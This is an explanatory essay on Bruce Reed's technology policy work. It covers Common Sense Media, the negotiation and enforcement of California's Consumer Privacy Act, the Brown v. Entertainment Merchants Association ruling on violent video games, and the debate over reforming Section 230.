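# Bruce Reed on technology regulation before AI: California's privacy law, Section 230 and children online

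## Bruce Reed, Common Sense Media and the law they wanted to change

Bruce Reed is an American policy adviser who has worked for the Democratic presidents Bill Clinton, Barack Obama and Joe Biden. As Biden's deputy chief of staff, he led the White House's policy work on artificial intelligence. Since March 2025 he has led the AI work of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates films, games and apps for parents and lobbies for laws to protect children online. He previously advised the group on technology policy from 2015 to 2020, and in that role helped negotiate the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the 2018 state law that gives Californians rights over the personal data businesses hold about them. He and the group's founder, Jim Steyer, also wrote a 2020 essay against Section 230, the 1996 federal provision that generally bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher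 of what its users post.

### Reed's route into technology policy

Reed grew up in a small town in Idaho, where his mother led the Democrats in the state senate when Republicans outnumbered them 31 to four. He studied English at Princeton and Oxford and began his career as chief speechwriter to Al Gore, then a senator. Results for America's *Bruce Reed*, a short profile, lists his later posts. He was policy director for Bill Clinton at the Democratic Leadership Council, a deputy manager of the 1992 presidential campaign, and then Clinton's chief domestic policy adviser, overseeing the 1994 crime bill and the 1996 welfare reform law. Under Obama he ran the staff of the Bowles-Simpson commission on the federal deficit, and from 2011 to 2013 he was chief of staff to Vice President Biden. He was president of the Broad Foundation, an education philanthropy in Los Angeles, for the next two years.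 According to Insurance Journal's *Top Biden Tech Advisor Is Critic of Internet Firms* (2020), a reprinted Reuters report, he also advised Emerson Collective, Laurene Powell Jobs's organization in Palo Alto.

In Sidecar's podcast interview *From White House Strategy to Youth Safety Tools*, Reed called himself "not a tech expert" and said he came to the subject as a parent. His children, now in their thirties, were growing up when the iPhone and social media arrived, and he and his wife struggled over when to say yes or no. They concluded that parents in both parties had the same problem, and Reed saw a political opening because few other issues still united Americans. He also argued that organizations go wrong when they place too much trust in experts who do not know how something affects ordinary people.

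Reed told this story years later, while promoting his current work, and its dates are imprecise. He places his move to California in the first Trump term, which began in 2017, while Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* (2025) dates his advisory role from 2015. He may have advised the group before he moved. He also leaves out that he once headed a foundation that "pushed very hard for more technology in the schools", as he recalled at an event that the AI company OpenAI published as *A Conversation with Common Sense Media's Bruce Reed* (2026). He said the technology had worked in some places, but only where the goal was clear and nobody treated it as the whole answer.

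### What Common Sense Media does and who pays for it

Steyer trained as a lawyer at Stanford, worked for the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, and in 1988 started a children's advocacy group called Children Now. He founded Common Sense in 2003 and sums up its work as "We rate, educate, and advocate". The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Common Sense Media Is Fighting for Kids* (2025) describes how these parts fit together. Freelance reviewers first rated films and television by age suitability, and later added games, apps and AI products. Because the ratings reach only parents who look for them, the group went into schools to reach other families, and in 2008 it launched a free course on life online that teachers deliver. The course now reaches about 91,000 schools, or about 70 percent of those in the country.

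The group's third activity is lobbying, where it has done far better in state capitals than in Washington. California passed an "eraser button" law, which requires websites to let minors remove what they have posted, and a law that bars educational sites from profiting from pupils' personal information. The group's efforts in Congress failed. Steyer told the Chronicle that Congress had been "missing in action for 30 years" on technology.

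Common Sense was a $34 million organization in 2025, and only about half of its revenue came from philanthropy. Its donors include the Gates Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and Craigslist founder Craig Newmark, who has given $10.5 million in recent years. Steyer's younger brother Tom, a former hedge fund manager who ran for governor of California in 2026, has given at least $5 million with his wife, according to LAist's *Tech regulation gets personal*. Twenty-one business partners provided another $10 million or so in 2024, just under a third of revenue. Some are cable and streaming companies that license the ratings. OpenAI, also a partner, works with the group on teacher training.

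The group therefore takes money from companies it wants governments to regulate. Steyer says he tells partners that he will criticize them anyway, and that they can stay away if they dislike it. Reed faced the same question about funding in 2026, when the group opened a Youth AI Safety Institute under his leadership, with Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest among its funders. In Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, he answered that the companies have no say in the tests, the results or what the institute publishes. The group's ratings give him some support, since it has called OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Anthropic's Claude "moderate risk". But they don't show whether the money affects which laws the group will fight for. Jamie Court, president of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, has worked with both Steyer brothers.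 He told CalMatters, in an article republished by LAist, that Jim goes somewhat easier on the companies than Tom would, because his job depends on dealing with them. These figures and arrangements all date from after Reed's first period with the group, so they are at most a rough guide to its position when he negotiated the privacy law.

### The video game law and the constitutional limit

One of the group's early campaigns ended in the Supreme Court and shaped later proposals. In 2005, a decade before Reed arrived, Common Sense pushed hard for a California law against selling or renting violent video games to minors. The law covered games in which a player could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault the image of a human being, if the game also appealed to a "deviant or morbid interest of minors", offended community standards of what is suitable for them, and lacked serious value for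 them. The packaging had to carry the label "18", and a seller who broke the law could be fined up to $1,000.

The games industry sued before the state could enforce the law, and the lower courts blocked the law. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the industry, seven to two, in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion treated video games as speech, like books and films. American law leaves a few historic categories of speech unprotected, including obscenity, but a legislature cannot add a category simply because it judges some speech too harmful. California had borrowed its wording from a New York law on selling sexual material to minors, which the Court had upheld in 1968, but Scalia wrote that obscenity covers sex and has never covered violence. He wrote that a state may protect children from harm but has no "free-floating power to restrict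 the ideas to which children may be exposed".

California's law then had to pass strict scrutiny, the test for laws that restrict speech because of its content. The state had to show that the law was narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. California conceded that it could not prove a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. Its main expert had found effects about as large from television violence, and the same effects in children watching Bugs Bunny cartoons, but the state had not restricted the cartoons. The law also let any parent, aunt or uncle give a child the games, which made little sense if the games were dangerous. The industry already ran a voluntary rating system to help parents. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, pointed out that about 20 percent of under-17s could still buy games rated for older players. Scalia thought that gap was too small to justify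 restricting speech.

Only five justices joined that reasoning. Justice Samuel Alito and Chief Justice John Roberts voted against the law because they found its terms too vague, and Alito warned the majority against assuming that a new technology is fundamentally the same as an old one. Steyer accused the Court of putting the industry's profits ahead of parents and children, according to *Game Over for Video Game Censorship* (2011), an Inside ALEC article defending the ruling.

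After *Brown*, a law that keeps particular content from children needs strong proof of harm, and it is vulnerable in court if ratings or parental controls could achieve much of the same result. Reed acknowledged this kind of difficulty in 2026 when Hendrix asked him about banning AI products in schools, saying that actual bans were "more of a challenge with the courts". The ruling has much less bearing on what a company may do with a child's data, because a limit on collecting or selling data does not, on its face, restrict what a child may see.

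### Privacy law and Section 230 around 2015

The United States had no general privacy statute when Reed began advising Common Sense. He told Sidecar that California's was "the first privacy law in the US", but Congress had passed a law on electronic eavesdropping in 1986 and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in 1998. Common Sense more accurately called California's law the first comprehensive consumer privacy law. The 1998 act requires websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13, but it gave older children no more protection than adults.

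Liability for what users post was different, because Congress had passed a law, Section 230, to prevent lawsuits over it. *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation* (Inserra, 2026), a defense of the law for the libertarian Cato Institute, recounts the two defamation cases that led to it. In 1991 a federal court dismissed a claim against CompuServe, an early online service, because the company did not know what was in a newsletter it carried. In 1995 a New York court held that a rival service, Prodigy, could be liable for a user's post because it had guidelines and removed posts that broke them. A company that tried to keep its message boards fit for families thus ran a greater legal risk than one that did not. Two members of Congress, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 to reverse that result. One of its stated policies, in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and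 screening of offensive material*, is to remove disincentives to develop filters that help parents control what their children see.

The provision protects online services in two ways. A court may not treat a service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided, and a service does not become liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. Courts have read the first protection broadly since 1997, when a federal appeals court decided Kenneth Zeran's case against America Online. Someone had posted his phone number on the service in hoax advertisements for merchandise that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran complained and the company took posts down, but new ones appeared and he received more threatening calls. The court held that he could not sue America Online over its decisions to publish, withdraw, postpone or alter what others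 had written.

Whether a website can be sued over content depends on who created it, as Brannon and Holmes (2024) explain in *Section 230*, a survey for Congress's research service. Suppose a newspaper's website runs an article by its own reporter that falsely accuses a builder of stealing from customers. The builder can sue the newspaper, because the article is the newspaper's own speech. If a reader posts the same accusation in the comments below the article or on a social network, the builder can sue the reader but not the newspaper or the network, even if the network knew about the post and left it up. Both companies have this platform immunity for what users write, but not for what their own staff write.

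Section 230 has exceptions, so Reuters overstated its reach in 2020 when it said the law made it impossible to sue internet companies over users' posts. The immunity has never applied to federal criminal prosecutions, so the Justice Department can charge a site that takes part in the sexual exploitation of children. It also does not apply to copyright and other intellectual property claims, or to wiretapping law. In April 2018, after Reed had joined Common Sense, Congress added an exception for certain sex trafficking claims. A company can also lose its protection by helping to create the illegal material. Courts at first shielded the classified advertising site Backpage, but later courts ruled against it because it had rewritten advertisements for sex trafficking.

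Courts have not settled how Section 230 applies to what a service does with other people's posts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), courts in most rulings so far have protected algorithms that treat the challenged material like any other content, while claims of flawed product design have had mixed results. Repealing Section 230 would not by itself make a company liable, since a plaintiff would still have to show that the company had broken some other law.

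### Data rights, liability and safety standards

Reed has backed three kinds of rule for technology companies, which take effect at different times. One is a right over data, which people can use without having been harmed. Under the CCPA, Californians can ask what a business knows about them and have it deleted. Another is liability, which applies after harm has occurred. An injured person sues, a court decides whether the company must pay, and other companies take more care because they could be sued too. Section 230 blocks such suits for most harm that comes from users' posts, which is why Reed and Steyer attacked it.

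Under a safety standard, someone tests products against a benchmark, preferably before anyone uses them, and either keeps those that fail off the market or tells buyers which ones failed. Reed (2026) drew on examples from older industries in *We Make Sure Kids' Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* Within a decade of the Consumer Product Safety Commission testing pajamas for fire resistance, he wrote, deaths from burning children's clothes fell from one a week to two a year. Electrocutions by hairdryer fell from 13 a year to one in seven years after Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing body, tightened its standard in the early 1990s. These before-and-after comparisons cannot show how much of the decline the tests caused. The testers also had different powers. The commission is a federal regulator that can force a product off the shelves, while the insurers' institute behind Reed's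 other example, car crash ratings, can only publish its findings.

The comparison with pajamas also has a legal weakness, which the video game law exposed. California had regulated a boxed product sold in shops, with a warning label and a fine for the seller, but the Supreme Court treated the games' content as speech. A company that makes games, social networks or chatbots may therefore have a free speech defense that a pajama manufacturer lacks whenever the standard depends on what its product shows or tells a child.

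## How the California Consumer Privacy Act was negotiated and what it does

The CCPA began as a ballot initiative, a proposed law that Californians can put to a statewide vote by gathering enough signatures. Its sponsor, Alastair Mactaggart, was a San Francisco real estate developer with no background in technology. According to CalMatters' *How did California's new law come about?*, a Google engineer told him at a dinner party that Americans would be alarmed to learn how much the company knew about them. In 2017, while Mactaggart was preparing his measure, state legislators gave in to pressure from technology companies and let a privacy bill stall.

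Mactaggart (2018) told a Senate committee in *Testimony of Alastair Mactaggart* that he spent 18 months on research, filed a first version in September 2017 and refiled it in October after comments from businesses and privacy advocates. He needed about 366,000 signatures and collected 629,000 between January and May 2018. During those months the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on nearly 87 million Facebook users. Mactaggart later wrote in CalMatters that the outcry gave his campaign an "unprecedented opportunity".

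Reports differ on how much each side spent. CapRadio (2018) put Mactaggart's spending at nearly $3.5 million, and CalMatters put it at $3.2 million. Google, Facebook, AT&T, Comcast and the California Chamber of Commerce joined the campaign against him. CalMatters reported that technology companies contributed $1 million, while Jefferson Public Radio (2018) reported a week before the deadline that opponents had matched $2 million from Mactaggart. Opponents were rumored to be planning to spend $100 million, but they did not.

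### Why both sides preferred a bill

A 2014 state law lets sponsors withdraw an initiative that has already qualified for the ballot if they would rather settle with the legislature. In 2018 the deadline for withdrawing was 28 June. A rule that voters passed in 2016 also barred legislators from taking a final vote on a bill until the public had been able to read it for 72 hours. *Negotiating and name-calling as California lawmakers head off ballot battles* (Los Angeles Times, 2018) explained that the negotiators therefore had to finish their text several days before that deadline.

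The pending vote gave companies and legislators different reasons to negotiate. Gizmodo reported that polls predicted the initiative would pass. Changing it afterwards would have required another initiative, so legislators would have lost most of their control over privacy law, and companies would have faced rules they could not lobby to soften. The initiative also contained a broad private right of action, which would have let individuals, not only the state, sue over nearly any violation. To defeat the initiative, companies would have had to campaign publicly against consumer privacy.

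Mactaggart also had reason to settle, because he could still lose in November. He told the Senate in 2019 that he preferred a certain law to an uncertain election. Two Democrats, Senator Bob Hertzberg and Assemblymember Ed Chau, reached a deal with him. Hertzberg said the talks had taken three months, according to IVN's *CA Sen. Bob Hertzberg Gets Candid On Landmark Privacy Initiative* (2018), but Mactaggart recalled that they became serious only in the last two weeks. The two legislators announced the bill on 22 June and offered it to opponents as "take it or leave it". Facebook had joined the opposition, but it said it supported the bill "while not perfect", in a statement quoted by Chris Reed in Cal Watchdog (2018).

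On 28 June the Senate passed the bill 36–0 and the Assembly passed it 69–0, according to IVN's *California Legislature Passes Most Sweeping Privacy Protection in Country* (2018). Governor Jerry Brown signed it less than two hours after the Assembly vote, and Mactaggart withdrew his measure.

The votes were unanimous, but many legislators disliked both the text and the rush, and one Assembly member, Jim Wood, compared that week's bargaining to extortion. The soda industry had used the same withdrawal rule to win a 12-year ban on new local soda taxes, and anyone with a few million dollars could use it too. Mactaggart admitted that rich people who can pay for signatures have enormous leverage over lawmakers, but he thought the tool was necessary when an industry already had strong influence over the Legislature.

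### Reed's part in the talks

Common Sense sponsored the bill, and Reed worked on it as the group's strategist. The fullest account of his role is a 2020 Reuters report, reprinted by Insurance Journal, which describes him negotiating with companies and legislators for the initiative's backers. Mactaggart told Reuters that Reed drafted language Apple could accept, which separated Apple from the other companies. According to Reuters, this made the initiative a more credible threat, and the rest of the industry then joined the negotiations. Hertzberg said Reed was the core of the group that worked on the last-minute bill. Mactaggart praised him for wanting a result and said he "wasn't an ideologue".

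Both witnesses were Reed's allies in the negotiation, and they spoke just after Biden's election, when people expected Reed to take a senior post. The report quotes nobody from Apple and does not describe the new language. Hertzberg also said that "this initiative would not have happened without Bruce". That is hard to accept if he meant the ballot measure, because by Mactaggart's account, he began his own research in January 2016 and a lawyer named James Harrison wrote the law.

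Documents from the time add little about Reed's role. Mactaggart's 2018 testimony credits Common Sense with supporting and co-sponsoring the bill. Mactaggart (2019), in *Testimony of Alastair Mactaggart*, closed by thanking five people, all from his own team, so Reed's absence from the list does not show that he did little. Common Sense's two press releases from that week quote Steyer and do not mention Reed, although such releases rarely name advisers. When Common Sense Media rehired Reed in 2025, it called him "a lead negotiator". Reed clearly took part in the bargaining, but the evidence that he was central to it comes from his allies and his employer.

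### What Californians can ask of a business

The law gives Californians three main rights over their personal data:

- **The right to know.** They can ask a business what data it holds on them, why it collected the data and what kinds of companies received it.
- **The right to delete.** They can tell a business to erase data it collected from them, with some exceptions.
- **The right to opt out of sale.** They can tell a business to stop selling their data. A "sale" need not involve cash. California treated the delivery company DoorDash as a seller because it had given customers' data to a marketing cooperative in return for other benefits, according to a table of cases from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026).

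A business may sell an adult's data unless the adult opts out, but it needs consent before selling the data of anyone under 16. If the child is young, a parent must give that consent.

Mactaggart chose to let adults opt out because he doubted that requiring businesses to ask for consent first, which is how he described Europe's approach, would protect people. He expected most people to click "I agree" for Google or Facebook but hesitate over an unfamiliar new company, which would help the largest companies. The drawback of his choice is that a business may still collect data and use it for its own purposes without asking.

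In some respects the final law went further than the initiative, as Mactaggart's 2018 testimony sets out.

| | Initiative | Law of June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Right to know | Categories of data only | The data itself and the purpose of collecting it |
| Right to delete | None | Yes, with exceptions |
| Consent needed to sell a minor's data | Under 13 | Under 16 |
| Higher prices for people who opt out | Banned | Allowed if tied to the value of the data |
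| Lawsuits by individuals | For nearly any violation | For data breaches only |

Common Sense had pushed for stronger protection of minors and for access and deletion rights, according to Steyer (2019), in *Written Testimony of James P. Steyer*. The haste led to drafting errors. The clause on prices, for example, referred to the value of the data "to the consumer" when the drafters meant its value to the business, and both sides promised to correct it the next year.

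### When a person can sue

Companies gained most from the limit on lawsuits. Suppose a retailer keeps an unencrypted file with the names and driver's license numbers of 10,000 Californians, and a thief copies it because the retailer neglected basic security. Each customer can sue. Since January 2025, a court can award each of them between $107 and $799, or their actual losses if those are higher (Cole and Ocampo, 2025, *Key updates to CCPA fines and penalties for 2025*). The retailer could owe between $1.07 million and $7.99 million even if no customer proved a loss. The original range was $100 to $750, and the state adjusts it for inflation every two years, next in January 2027.

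If the retailer instead guards the file well but sells it to an advertising company after all 10,000 customers have told it not to, the CCPA does not let any of them sue. Only the state can act, and *California Privacy Protection Agency increases fines and penalties for 2025* (Orrick, 2024) puts the maximum fine at $2,663 per violation. Clym, a compliance company, gives a limit of $7,988 for intentional violations and those involving children under 16. If the state counted one violation per customer, the maximum would be $26.6 million, or $79.9 million for an intentional sale.

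In theory, then, the unwanted sale could cost the retailer far more than the breach. But the customers would receive none of the fine, and the retailer would pay nothing unless officials noticed the sale and had the staff to pursue it.

### Too weak for some, too costly for others

Privacy groups accepted the law but were not satisfied with it. In August 2018 nineteen of them, including the ACLU of California and Common Sense's lobbying arm, signed a letter published by the Consumer Federation of America (2018). They called the law a first step that was "by no means fully protective". The following year Steyer, whose organization had sponsored the CCPA, described to the Senate much of what the law lacked. He said that people should be able to enforce their own rights in court, that companies should need consent before selling anyone's data, and that the law should limit how companies use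 data themselves.

Business groups objected to the speed of the law's passage and to its cost, which would not fall only on technology giants. CalChamber Alert's *Closer Look at Privacy Law* (2018) complained that the governor had signed the law less than a week after its text became public, to avoid what the chamber considered a worse initiative. The law covers businesses with annual revenue above a threshold, originally $25 million and now $26.625 million, but it also reached smaller firms that handled many people's data. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an industry think tank, calculated that it could apply to a company with as few as 137 transactions a day, according to Route Fifty's *Without a Federal Privacy Law, States Are Left to Figure Out How* (2019). That is about 50,000 a year, which a busy shop could reach.

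The law's defenders could answer the privacy groups by citing the bill that stalled in 2017. Mactaggart told CapRadio that legislators could have taken up privacy at any time in the previous 25 years, but that the big technology companies had always prevented it. Consumer Watchdog, which would have campaigned for the initiative, backed the compromise because it improved on existing law and would be easier to amend.

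This is a good argument that the law was better than no law. It is a weaker argument that the law was better than the initiative, which polls showed was likely to pass and which would have let people sue over the sale of their data. But the initiative would not have given people a right to delete their data, and it would have protected fewer minors. Whether the bargain was better for consumers depends on how much lawsuits over data sales would have achieved, which advocates disagreed about. According to CalMatters, many other groups pressed for a wider right to sue in 2019, but Mactaggart did not.

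### The fights in Sacramento and Washington

Because the law would not take effect until January 2020, both sides had time to change it. In 2019 the state's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, proposed stronger enforcement, and companies backed several bills to narrow the law. One would have exempted targeted advertising. Another, AB 873, would have loosened the definition of "deidentified" data, which companies may use freely because it supposedly cannot identify anyone. A third, AB 1416, would have widened the exemptions for government and fraud detection. Steyer warned in a CalMatters commentary, *Lawmakers must protect the California Consumer Privacy Act, not weaken it*, that AB 1416 would let a company escape much of the law by contracting to supply information to a government agency.

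Those bills failed, and the legislature passed only five modest amendments, according to Consumer Reports' *Privacy groups praise CA legislators for upholding privacy law against industry pressure*. The campaign for more lawsuits also failed. The compromise had left the law open to later lobbying, as the companies wanted, but that lobbying gained them little in the first year.

The Intercept's *Big Tech Is Appealing to Congress to Help Get Around California's New* (2018) reported that within three months of the signing, some of the biggest companies also told senators that they favored a federal privacy law. Mactaggart feared that a weaker federal law would preempt, or override, California's and take away rights that Californians had just gained.

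In Compliance Week, Steyer (2018) argued for individual state laws over a federal mandate. In Senate testimony in May 2019, he explained that he wanted a federal law at least as strong as California's, which states could then add to. He said states had moved first on data security and classroom technology, and could react faster than Congress when technology changed. He called a weak federal law that preempted state laws "a travesty of justice", and said it would also override Illinois's law on biometric data and Vermont's register of data brokers, companies that trade in data on people they have no dealings with.

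Supporters of preemption worried about a patchwork of state rules, each with separate compliance costs and fines. The Free State Foundation (2019), a free-market think tank, also argued that California's legislature was setting rules for people in other states, who had no vote in its elections. Microsoft had announced in November 2019 that it would give the CCPA's core rights to all its American customers, and the foundation expected other companies to follow because a single national program is cheaper to run.

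Reed counts this effect as a success. He told Hendrix in 2026 that he would prefer national laws, but a strong law in the companies' home state "can become a standard for the country". Microsoft's decision supports his view, but it was voluntary, and customers outside California had no right under the CCPA if the company reversed the decision.

Both positions depend on what Congress would pass. A federal law as strong as California's would have resolved most of Steyer's complaint, though it would have prevented states from going further. A weak one would have given companies the single rule they wanted but weakened Californians' privacy protections. Congress passed neither in the years that followed.

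### Stronger enforcement since 2020

California began enforcing the law in July 2020. That November, more than 9.3 million people voted for Proposition 24, a second Mactaggart initiative, which strengthened the CCPA and widened the right to sue over breaches but still did not let people sue over an unwanted sale of their data. It also created a separate regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, now known as CalPrivacy. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the agency had 54 positions and a budget of about $15.8 million that year.

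Penalties were slow to arrive. The cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million in August 2022, after the attorney general found that it had sold customers' data without telling them and had ignored their requests to opt out. Cases came faster in 2026. General Motors agreed in May to pay $12.75 million for sharing data from connected cars. In November the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, fined FedEx $2.975 million, the car rental company Hertz $1.55 million and the clothing retailer Filson $217,987. It also ordered Filson to stop selling or sharing customers' device data with advertising companies until it could certify that it complied, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026).

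The FedEx case resembles the unwanted sale in the example above. CalPrivacy's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026) alleges that the company said it did not sell or share personal information while it took part in advertising that tracked people across websites. Its cookie controls also did not work properly. The agency fined FedEx and required it to test its systems every quarter, which an individual lawsuit might not have achieved. But these failings came more than six years after the right to opt out took effect, and the fine was small for a company of that size.

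The agency has also written new rules. Since January 2026, businesses have had to assess the risks before they use personal data in ways that could seriously threaten privacy. From January 2027, those that use automated systems for major decisions, such as hiring or housing, must let consumers opt out. The first cybersecurity audit certificates are due in 2028. Californians can also use a state website to tell every registered data broker to delete their data with a single request. The 2018 law's right to delete did not always cover brokers, because they get their data from other companies.

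Much of the recent enforcement concerns the opt-out signal, a browser setting that tells every website a person visits not to sell or share their data. Mactaggart described it to the Senate in 2019 as a central part of the law, since few people would opt out one site at a time. He expected browser makers to add the setting themselves. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Opt Me Out Act, which requires them to do so from January 2027. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) reported in August 2026 that the agency had told its staff to begin writing formal rules on how businesses must respond to the signal.

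## The argument against Section 230 and its critics

No state can repeal a federal law, so the California bargain left platform immunity unchanged. Reed and Steyer wrote about that immunity in an essay for *Which Side of History?* (2020), an anthology on technology and democracy that Steyer edited. Reed was by then a leading technology adviser to Joe Biden, who wanted to repeal Section 230, and critics read the essay as a sign of what a Biden administration might do. Because the essay was written jointly, its statements cannot safely be attributed to Reed alone.

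Reed and Steyer argued that Congress created Section 230's immunity to encourage companies to remove harmful material, and that courts then extended it to companies that barely try. They said these companies profit from the material through advertising while children suffer much of the harm, so platforms should be held responsible for content they earn money from or promote. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, attacked their essay passage by passage in *Biden's Top Tech Advisor Trots Out Dangerous Ideas For 'Reforming' Section 230*.

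### What Congress intended and what courts did

The law's history supports the essay's starting point. Reed and Steyer quoted the law's co-author Chris Cox, who said its purpose was "to help clean up the internet". A year earlier, Common Sense Media's *The Internet's "Safe Harbor" Is Not Safe for Kids* (2019) had quoted Wyden as saying that companies should police their platforms responsibly in return for protection. The law professor Danielle Citron wrote that explainer in the first person, so it is evidence of the group's position but not of Reed's.

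But Congress did not write this bargain into the statute. The explainer concedes in a footnote that the good-faith condition applies only when a company removes content, not when it leaves content up. Courts that shielded careless companies were therefore partly following the text.

According to the explainer, courts protected even sites that republished material they knew was unlawful, and sites that solicited illegal content while making sure nobody could identify who had supplied it. Reed and Steyer concluded that the law had come to protect platforms that do "little or nothing" to enforce their own standards.

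Masnick replied that this was plainly untrue of Facebook, the essay's main target. The company employed tens of thousands of moderators and, by his account, spent more on moderation than Twitter earned. Reed and Steyer themselves complained that Facebook had hired low-wage moderators "by the thousands". Citron instead named 8chan, 4chan and Omegle as places where predators and harassers find victims. The evidence is therefore good for sites that tolerate abuse but much weaker for Facebook. Reed and Steyer could still argue that Facebook moderates badly, but a court would then need a standard for how well a company must moderate.

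### Advertising and harm to children

Reed and Steyer thought immunity had saved platforms "countless billions", and that the only real way to moderate content was "to moderate the business model". Masnick answered that advertisers push companies to moderate content. Several pulled their advertisements from Facebook in 2020, and he credited them with making the company rethink its policies.

Both accounts can be right. Advertisers object when their brands appear beside a video of a massacre, but they have little reason to mind a 12-year-old watching harmless clips for four hours. Pressure from advertisers may therefore reduce shocking content without reducing the time children spend online, which became a central issue in the lawsuits of 2026.

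The explainer contains more evidence about children's use of social media than about harm. The share of teenagers who used it more than once a day rose from 34 percent in 2012 to 70 percent in 2018. Among parents who let children of 11 or younger watch YouTube, 61 percent said the child had come across unsuitable content there, but neither this figure nor the rise in use shows that anyone's health suffered.

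Research on social media's effects on adolescents' health is mixed. The U.S. Surgeon General warned in May 2023 that adolescents who spent over three hours a day on social media had twice the risk of poor mental health. But the underlying study did not assign teenagers to different amounts of use, so some may have spent more time online because they were already unhappy. In December 2023 a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found that the research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

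Better evidence of causation comes from a 2022 study by the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, who compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. They found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. But the students were young adults using an early version of Facebook, without today's endless recommended videos. Such research makes it plausible that social media harms some young people. It cannot establish how much of the wider rise in teenage distress social media caused, or which features are to blame.

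### The First Amendment objection

Masnick's most serious objection is to the comparison with pollution, and even conclusive proof of harm would not remove it. Unlike factory smoke, much of the speech that Reed and Steyer wanted platforms to pay for has constitutional protection. Goodman and Whittington pointed out in a paper for the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute, that people often credit Section 230 with protecting platforms from liability for hate speech when the First Amendment does so.

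Supporters of Citron's approach replied in Tech Policy Press that this objection does not deal with the carelessness of platforms, which Congress could constitutionally address by amending Section 230. That is a fair answer when a company ignores illegal conduct, but not when the speech is cruel or frightening yet lawful. The essay's term "harmful content" covered both.

### Three remedies

The essay's most modest remedy was to add more exceptions to Section 230, like the 2018 exception for sex trafficking, usually called FOSTA. Reed and Steyer described that law as a small step and suggested a similar exception for revenge porn, the posting of someone's intimate images without consent.

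Masnick considered FOSTA a failure. Craigslist closed its dating section, which he said cleared the way for Facebook's own dating service. He also argued that the law endangered sex workers, made it harder for police to find traffickers, and led to more sex advertisements online.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed FOSTA in June 2021, and its findings supported part of this criticism. By that March, prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offense only once, relying on older laws instead, and no victim had won damages under FOSTA. The office also reported that the trade had scattered across more platforms, some of them abroad, making evidence harder to gather. FOSTA was not the only cause of that scattering, because authorities had seized Backpage, the largest site for such advertisements, days before the president signed the law.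 Still, the review gives little reason to treat FOSTA as a model.

Common Sense's explainer had rejected this method a year before the essay. Citron argued that a list of exceptions would always leave out some kinds of wrongdoing, and that Congress would probably not keep the list up to date.

She preferred conditional immunity to further exceptions, as did Reed and Steyer. Citron and Benjamin Wittes, a scholar at the Brookings Institution, had proposed in 2017 to protect only a service that "takes reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses of its services". A court would look at a company's practices as a whole, so the company would not lose its immunity over one missed post. The court would also consider size and technology. A network with millions of posts a day could not answer every complaint immediately, but it might be able to detect copies of an image it had already removed.

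Masnick objected that almost every site moderates, so Facebook and YouTube would pass the test easily and nothing would change. He also objected that small sites would have to match whatever the largest companies did. These objections are in tension, since a test that nearly everyone passes should not ruin small companies. Citron had also said that the standard would vary from site to site.

The cost of litigation is a better objection. A judge can often dismiss a case under the present law before the parties collect evidence, but deciding whether a company acted reasonably usually requires evidence, so a small site could win and still be bankrupted by legal costs. Citron (2023) acknowledged that the 2017 proposal had not explained how reasonableness would work in practice.

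The most radical remedy was to throw out Section 230 and start again under the polluter pays principle. Reed and Steyer wrote that platforms should be responsible for "any content that generates revenue". A platform that sold advertisements beside harmful content would be complicit, and one whose algorithms promoted such content would have to help repair the damage.

These are two separate rules. A revenue rule would cover nearly everything on a site funded by advertising, including a local newspaper's comment section, but would exempt a hobby forum without ads. A promotion rule would cover only what a company chooses to promote, whatever the company's size or income.

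### How the remedies would work in practice

The essay mentioned a 12-year-old girl in Georgia whose suicide was streamed live. Suppose a platform leaves such a video up after viewers report it. Showing it is generally not a crime, so the child's family would probably sue for negligence. They would have to persuade a court that the company owed them or the child a duty of care, and that its delay contributed to the child's death or to their own suffering.

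An exception modeled on FOSTA would help this family only if Congress had anticipated their situation. Under conditional immunity, a large company could defend itself by showing that it had moderators, a reporting button and software that finds copies. The polluter pays rule would favor the family if the company had run advertisements beside the video or recommended it. A small site that could not afford to monitor live broadcasts around the clock would probably stop offering them.

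Suppose a pupil posts that a 14-year-old girl in the same class is ugly and has no friends, and an advertisement for shoes appears next to the post. The post is cruel, but it is an opinion and contains no threat, so it usually breaks no law, and the girl would have nobody to sue even if Section 230 were repealed. Congress would have to create a new liability for lawful speech, and the courts would probably strike it down, as they did California's video game law. If the new liability survived, a small site with advertisements would have good reason to delete anything unkind or close its comments, because either would cost less than asking a lawyer about each post.

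The case for reform is strongest when a platform recommends a dangerous stunt to a child. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died in 2021 after TikTok recommended a video of the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. In August 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia allowed her mother's lawsuit to continue because it regarded the recommendation as TikTok's own speech. Her mother could argue that the company had shown the video to a child who had not looked for it. She would still have to prove that TikTok was negligent or its product defective, and that this caused the death.

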